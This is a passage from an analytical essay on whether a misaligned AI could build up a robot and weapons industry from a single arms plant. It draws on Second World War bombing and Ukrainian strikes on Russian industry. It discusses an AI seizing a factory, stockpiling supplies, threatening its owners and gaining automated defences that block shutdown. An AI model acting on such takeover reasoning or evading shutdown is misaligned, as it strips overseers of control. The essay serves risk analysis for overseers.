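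These limits are probably too generous to the AI, because they assume that its industry would keep doubling every year after everyone stopped trading with it. They leave out any value the weapons might have. But they support Lifland's view that a misaligned AI would usually gain more by staying inside a trusted company. An AI that people already refused to deal with would have no investment to lose, so it could gain up to a year.

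### What a dollar value leaves out

The formula's greatest weakness is that it counts a dollar of forging presses as equal to a dollar of chips. An industry that lacks one essential part has a g of zero, however much its other machines are worth. With g at zero, a new plant would save P/I years if outsiders kept investing, which is 11 days for a $2 billion plant and $68 billion a year of investment. If they did not, the AI would have twice as many machines but still could not use them to build more. The first row of the table should therefore show no time saved for an openly hostile AI with no chips or reducers, because it would never reach a full industry with or without the plant.

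A plant might instead supply what the industry needed to grow faster. Suppose an AI could double its industry every two years without heavy forging equipment and every year with it. A thousandfold expansion would then take ten years with the equipment instead of twenty, a far greater saving than any in the table. A gear factory or a machine-tool maker could plausibly have this effect. A shell works might, if large forgings were scarce, but a drone plant probably would not.

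### How fast has production grown in wartime?

Nobody has ever run an economy without workers, so there is no direct test of a one-year doubling time. The closest evidence comes from cases when governments suddenly wanted far more of some product. Epoch AI compared yearly growth in production before and after several such shocks. A multiplier of 2 means production doubled in a year.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after |
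|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

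Epoch AI finds that the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases it considers most comparable to robots. The figure for drones looks too low for attack drones alone, given how quickly Ukraine's output grew, and may reflect slower growth across drones of all kinds.

Output of several of these products doubled in less than a year, with human managers and 1940s machines, so a doubling time of a year is not absurd for something as complicated as a tank. But tank makers drew on an enormous economy that already had steelworks, power stations and railways, and did not have to double those every six months as well. Wartime production therefore shows how fast output can grow when I in the equation is very large, but it is weak evidence about g.

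The two Ukrainian cases are closer to the plants an AI might capture. Shell makers' output took about 16 months to double, even though they had willing governments, experienced staff and a product they already knew how to make. Slow orders and cautious budgets probably caused some of that delay, and a determined AI could avoid them. Even with strong demand, output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled only about every two years, according to Forethought.

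Synthetic rubber may be the most useful comparison, because the United States had to build the industry almost from scratch. A captured plant that lost its suppliers would face the same task for reducers, magnets or chips. Rubber production grew more than fourfold a year, but it started close to zero, where a single new factory can multiply output many times. Epoch AI says building the industry took four years, even with huge government funding and wartime urgency.

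At Binder's pace, an economy that had everything it needed would grow 16-fold in those four years. An AI that had to spend four years replacing one supplier would lose far more time than a $2 billion plant could save it. The AI might work faster than wartime officials did, since Epoch AI's comparisons all involve human engineers and managers. But it would also probably have to replace more than one supplier, without help from the rest of the American economy.

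## Could a captured plant survive long enough to matter?

Even on the faster estimates, a robot industry would take about a year to double, and a captured plant might need months of retooling before it could contribute. A power company can disconnect a factory in minutes, so whether an AI had enough time would depend mostly on what the plant's owners wanted. The AI might be holding the plant openly against a company and a government that wanted it back, or the owners might still trust the AI and approve of what the plant was making.

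If an AI held a plant openly, the owners would know almost at once. They might hesitate to bomb it because it could contain workers and explosives, and because they would hope to use it again, but they would have no reason to keep supplying it. Nobody has retaken a factory from an AI, so the best evidence comes from wars in which one country tried to stop another's arms production.

### The raids on Schweinfurt

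Tanks, aircraft engines and machine tools all need ball bearings, which let shafts turn smoothly. In 1943, plants around the German town of Schweinfurt made about half of the country's supply. *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, the report of the official US Strategic Bombing Survey, which used German records and interviews with German officials, describes what happened when American bombers attacked the plants.

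The first raid, on 17 August 1943, severely damaged the plants, and in September they made only 35% as many bearings as before. If other makers' output stayed the same, Germany had lost about a third of its supply. A second raid on 14 October also did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers, and another 138 were damaged. They did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

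Germany used the break to recover. The government gave one official unlimited priority to requisition workers and materials, and the industry spread its production over more sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings, and factories drew on large stocks. The bombs had also damaged buildings much more than machines. By autumn 1944, despite further raids, output had returned to its old level. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production."

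Aircraft factories recovered too. In February and March 1944, bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany, yet the German air force accepted more planes in March than in January. Damage to cities could also free up workers. In American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024), a former member of the Survey's staff recalls that after the British raids on Hamburg, people who had worked in banks, restaurants and shops became available to the shipyards.

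The synthetic oil plant at Leuna did much worse. Bombers stopped production there on 12 May 1944, and several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. But the bombers returned on 28 May, and they attacked the plant 22 times in all. Leuna averaged 9% of its capacity from the first attack until the end of the war. The bombers dropped about 18,000 tons of bombs on it, only about 50% more than on Schweinfurt. The main differences were that the attackers returned before the repairs had achieved much, and that an oil plant is too large and complicated to split up and move.

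Losing Leuna also stopped other plants. Germany's largest synthetic rubber works depended on Leuna's hydrogen. The oil plants also supplied much of the nitrogen for explosives, and when it ran short, munitions workers had to mix rock salt into the explosive in shells. An industry can therefore have a single weak point, but bearings were not one for Germany in 1943, because it had stocks, substitutes and time.

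### Ukrainian strikes on Russian arms plants

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *New analysis reveals scale of Ukrainian attacks on Russian industrial capacity* (2026) counts about 3,400 Ukrainian strikes on Russian industry since the start of the war, using reports from more than 700 Telegram channels. Much less is known about how much production Russia has lost to the strikes. Most of the figures come from Ukrainian intelligence, which has reasons to emphasise both the strikes' success and the size of the remaining threat, while Russian officials often deny any damage.

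The clearest loss is Russia's only optical-fibre plant, at Saransk. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use optical fibre to control drones that radio jamming cannot stop. The plant has made nothing since Ukrainian strikes in April and May 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Forced to Rely on Chinese Optical Fiber Imports* (2026). In *Stocks ending, production at a standstill, russia is short of optic fiber*, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine says it does not expect the plant to restart before the end of 2027.

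But Russia still got its fibre, buying nearly 60 million kilometres in 2025, about 15 times what the Saransk plant used to make in a year. Chinese suppliers filled the gap and raised their prices as much as threefold, according to The Insider's *How much are drone coils these days?*. Worldwide demand, including from AI data centres, caused some of that increase. The strikes closed the plant for years, but Russia could keep flying the drones because another country was willing to sell it fibre.

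Results at chemical plants are more mixed. A February 2026 strike on a plant in Dorogobuzh took about 5% of Russia's ammonium nitrate output offline until at least May, according to LB.ua (2026). Nevinnomyssk Azot, which supplies ingredients for explosives, stopped temporarily after a strike in June 2025. It must have restarted, because Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones hit Russian chemical plant that feeds Moscow’s shell production* lists at least three more attacks that year and another afterwards. In October 2025, Ukraine said it had hit the Sverdlov plant, reportedly Russia's only significant maker of two important high explosives, but the regional governor said no industrial facilities were damaged (Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine says it struck major Russian explosives factory, oil terminal* (2025)).

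Russia's output of artillery ammunition has grown more than seventeenfold since 2021, to about 7 million rounds in 2025, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*. The agency says only two Russian sites produce the concentrated nitric acid needed for gunpowder on a large scale, and it thinks a major disruption there would very probably interrupt ammunition production across the country.

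The effect of strikes is hard to measure, as estimates of Russian missile production show. In July 2026, an aviation expert said Ukrainian strikes had cut monthly production of the Iskander-M ballistic missile from 60 to 50 and of the Kh-101 cruise missile from 70 to 60 (NV's *Ukrainian intelligence data reveals drop in monthly Russian missile manufacturing* (2026)). But a deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence later said that Russia had made 87 Kh-101s in July alone (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's missile plan is on track*). By October, the agency's estimate for the Iskander-M was up to 65 a month (NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026)). The estimates are probably too rough to detect a change of ten missiles a month.

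Production can also rise while staying below what it would have been without the strikes. Militarnyi's *Strikes Against the Military Industry and Sanctions Derail Russia's Plans* argues that this happened with the Iskander-M. Its evidence includes debris showing that Russia fired many of the missiles soon after making them, which suggests it had few in reserve. The Economist concluded in June that Ukraine's strikes had hurt Russian military production more than most people believed, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia loses billions as Ukrainian strikes hit oil revenues* (2026). Still, *Red Star Rising* (Connolly, 2026) finds that Russia's defence industry has been more resilient than many people expected in 2022, partly because it reorganised its supply networks.

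### A plant without an economy behind it

German bearing makers could move production to other towns, and Russian cable makers could buy fibre from China. An AI that openly held one plant would have nowhere else to move production and probably no one willing to sell to it. It also could not call on a national workforce. Germany used as many as 350,000 people to repair, disperse and rebuild its oil plants, while a captured plant might have a few hundred, many of whom would want to leave. The history of industrial recovery is about countries, so it would be relevant to an AI that had taken over a whole country, as in Turchin's scenario, but it gives little reason to expect that an AI with a single factory could recover.

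The owners might be able to stop production without damaging the plant, by having its electricity switched off. The 1944 attacks on German truck makers never targeted Ford's truck factory in Cologne, but the Survey found that its production fell sharply because bombing destroyed its supplies of components and power. In January 2026, a Russian attack on Ukraine's electricity grid forced the Zaporizhstal steelworks to suspend production within about two days, according to OSW, a Polish research centre.

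A power cut would affect a shell factory more than a drone plant. Forging presses, furnaces and large lathes use a lot of electricity, while workers assembling small drones need little more than lights, soldering irons and test equipment. A drone plant might keep running for some time on generators or solar panels. But if it relied on frequent deliveries, as most drone makers do, it would run out of parts sooner than a shell factory would run out of steel.

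Japan's experience in the Second World War shows how production falls when deliveries are cut. By mid-1944, attacks on shipping had reduced its imports of coal and ore by two thirds. The Survey estimated that by August 1945, the blockade would have reduced Japanese war production to 40 to 50% below its peak even without air attacks on cities or factories. In July 1945, plants that had suffered no direct damage were producing 54% of their peak output, compared with 27% for damaged plants. Some of the loss at undamaged plants came from absent workers and the confusion caused by air raids rather than from the blockade. But Japan could still draw on mines, farms, railways and an empire, which a captured plant would not have.

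Spare parts would run out more slowly. A lathe can keep working for months with worn bearings or a leaking seal, though the parts it makes become less accurate. Cutting tools wear out much faster, and even Ukraine's motor makers import almost all of their milling cutters. An AI could make some replacements in a good toolroom, but that would take time away from making robots.

### How long would stocks last?

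An AI might stockpile supplies before it lost its suppliers. Stocks helped Germany survive the loss of bearings, but they only delayed the oil shortage. Once Germany was using more oil than it made, its reserves lasted about six months.

Growth makes the problem worse, because a growing industry uses more of everything each month. If a stock would last T years at today's rate of use, and the industry grows at rate g, the stock actually lasts

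t = ln(1 + gT) / g years.

For an industry that doubles every year, g is 0.69. A year's supply at the initial rate of use would then last about nine months, and four years' supply would last less than two years. The United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry. If an AI needed that long to replace one supplier, it would have to start with almost 22 years' supply to keep doubling its industry every year in the meantime.

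The AI might be able to stockpile small items such as chips, if it knew exactly which ones it would need. Stockpiling steel, fuel or batteries would be much harder, because they are bulky and in some cases deteriorate. The AI could make its stocks last longer by not growing, but then it would only be keeping the plant running.

### Could its own weapons protect it?

Most arms plants don't make weapons that could defend them against an air force. Small attack drones might make it dangerous for soldiers to enter the site, as might shells if the AI had guns and crews to fire them, but neither can stop a ballistic missile. Even countries with modern air defences find that difficult. During a shortage of American Patriot interceptors in early November 2026, Ukraine shot down only three of 17 Russian ballistic missiles in one night, according to *Russia has capacity to produce over 200 ballistic,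 cruise missiles per month* (Terajima, 2026).

A plant that made air-defence missiles, like the one planned for Volkswagen's old site in Osnabrück, would be better protected, but it would still need radars, launchers and a steady supply of new missiles. Defending factories takes a lot of industry. In 1944, about 30% of the guns and about 20% of the larger shells Germany made were for anti-aircraft use, according to EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022). More than half of the electrical industry's arms production went into radar and signals equipment for air defence. The bombers still reached every known aircraft plant. Late in the war, explosives were so scarce that anti-aircraft crews had orders to fire only at planes attacking the sites they guarded, and only when sure of a hit.

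Weapons stocks would not last long in a serious fight either. Ukrainian intelligence estimated in October that Russia had up to 700 ballistic missiles. Ukraine's defence minister said in November that Russia had fired 153 in the past month (RBC-Ukraine's *One ballistic missile per five hours*). At that rate, the stock would last about four and a half months if production stopped. Russia also has a reserve of about 6,200 long-range Geran drones, its version of the Iranian Shahed. It launched about 5,300 Shaheds in October 2025, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October*. At that rate, the reserve would last five weeks. One plant's warehouse would hold far less than the stocks of a large country at war.

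An AI could save its weapons by using them only as a threat. Threatening the owners might persuade them to wait, but it would not make the factory more productive. When Japan surrendered, its army weapons factories were producing less than half as much as at their peak, even though 97% of the country's stocks of guns, shells and other military supplies were safe in underground or scattered stores.

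An openly held plant might therefore run for days or weeks without outside power, or for some months if it had its own electricity and large stocks. Retooling alone could take most of that time. The AI might still assemble a few hundred robots from parts it had already stored, and these could be useful if it had somewhere else to send them. Growing a full industry at the site would take years, and the AI would almost certainly not have that long.

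### When the owners approve

A plant with its owners' support would have power, deliveries, repairs and an army to defend it. The Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, where Russia makes most of its long-range attack drones, is under human control, but it shows how much that support can help. It has kept growing during a war in which Ukraine regularly attacks Russian factories.

NV reports that Russian government orders for attack drones and decoys have passed 100,000 a year, and that the authorities have greatly enlarged Alabuga's assembly lines. By September 2026, Alabuga had five more production halls, where workers assemble drones using Chinese parts (Zoria (2026), in *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles*). The next month, *Росія посилила захист дронових заводів в "Алабузі" (ФОТО)* (Костенко, 2026) reported 33 air-defence positions around Alabuga. An earlier Ukrainian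 estimate, quoted by Re:Russia, put Russia's total output at just over 220 attack and decoy drones a day. By October 2026 it was about 330, but that figure also includes reconnaissance drones. In January, Ukraine had struck another drone factory, in Taganrog, while production at Alabuga continued to expand (Aris (2026), in *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory*).

Approval also makes slow growth much less of a problem, which gives Lifland's patient AI a large advantage over one that seizes a factory. An openly hostile AI might fail because its industry took two years to double instead of one, but an AI whose owners were happy with its work could wait. It could buy reducers and chips like any other customer, and if a machine arrived late, it would be delayed a few weeks but wouldn't lose the plant.

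The owners could still decide to stop production. In April 2026, Russia stopped making Kinzhal and Kh-32 missiles and moved the money and components to ones it considered more accurate. A government can do this when managers and workers follow its orders. If a misaligned AI ran the plant, the important question would be whether the owners could still enforce such a decision.

In this case, then, the danger comes from what the owners approve, and nobody has to capture anything. They might have a good military reason for each request:

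| What the owners approve | Ordinary reason | Effect if the AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| More shells or drones | Wartime demand | More weapons, but little help in building an industry |
| Robots for dangerous jobs | Fewer people near explosives | Less need for human workers |
| Machine tools and robot parts | Less dependence on foreign suppliers | Higher closure |
| On-site power and large stocks | Production can continue during attacks | Cutting off supplies works more slowly |
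| Automated defences | Protection from drones and missiles | The owners may be unable to force a shutdown |

Of these measures, ordering more shells is the most obviously military but the least worrying for the growth of a robot industry. Machine tools look harmless but could matter much more. Any government that had studied Schweinfurt or Saransk would want several of the other measures. A country that depends on two sites for an essential acid has good reason to build more, and a drone maker that has lost its Chinese suppliers has good reason to make its own motors. These steps would make the country safer if a trustworthy AI were in charge, but under a misaligned one they would remove the dependence that made an openly held plant so easy to stop.

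Owners could track this risk by estimating how long the plant would keep working if they withdrew their approval and cut off its power, parts and staff. Most arms plants today would probably last between a few hours and a few months. The risk would become much more serious if a plant could run long enough for the AI to replace whatever the owners had cut off.
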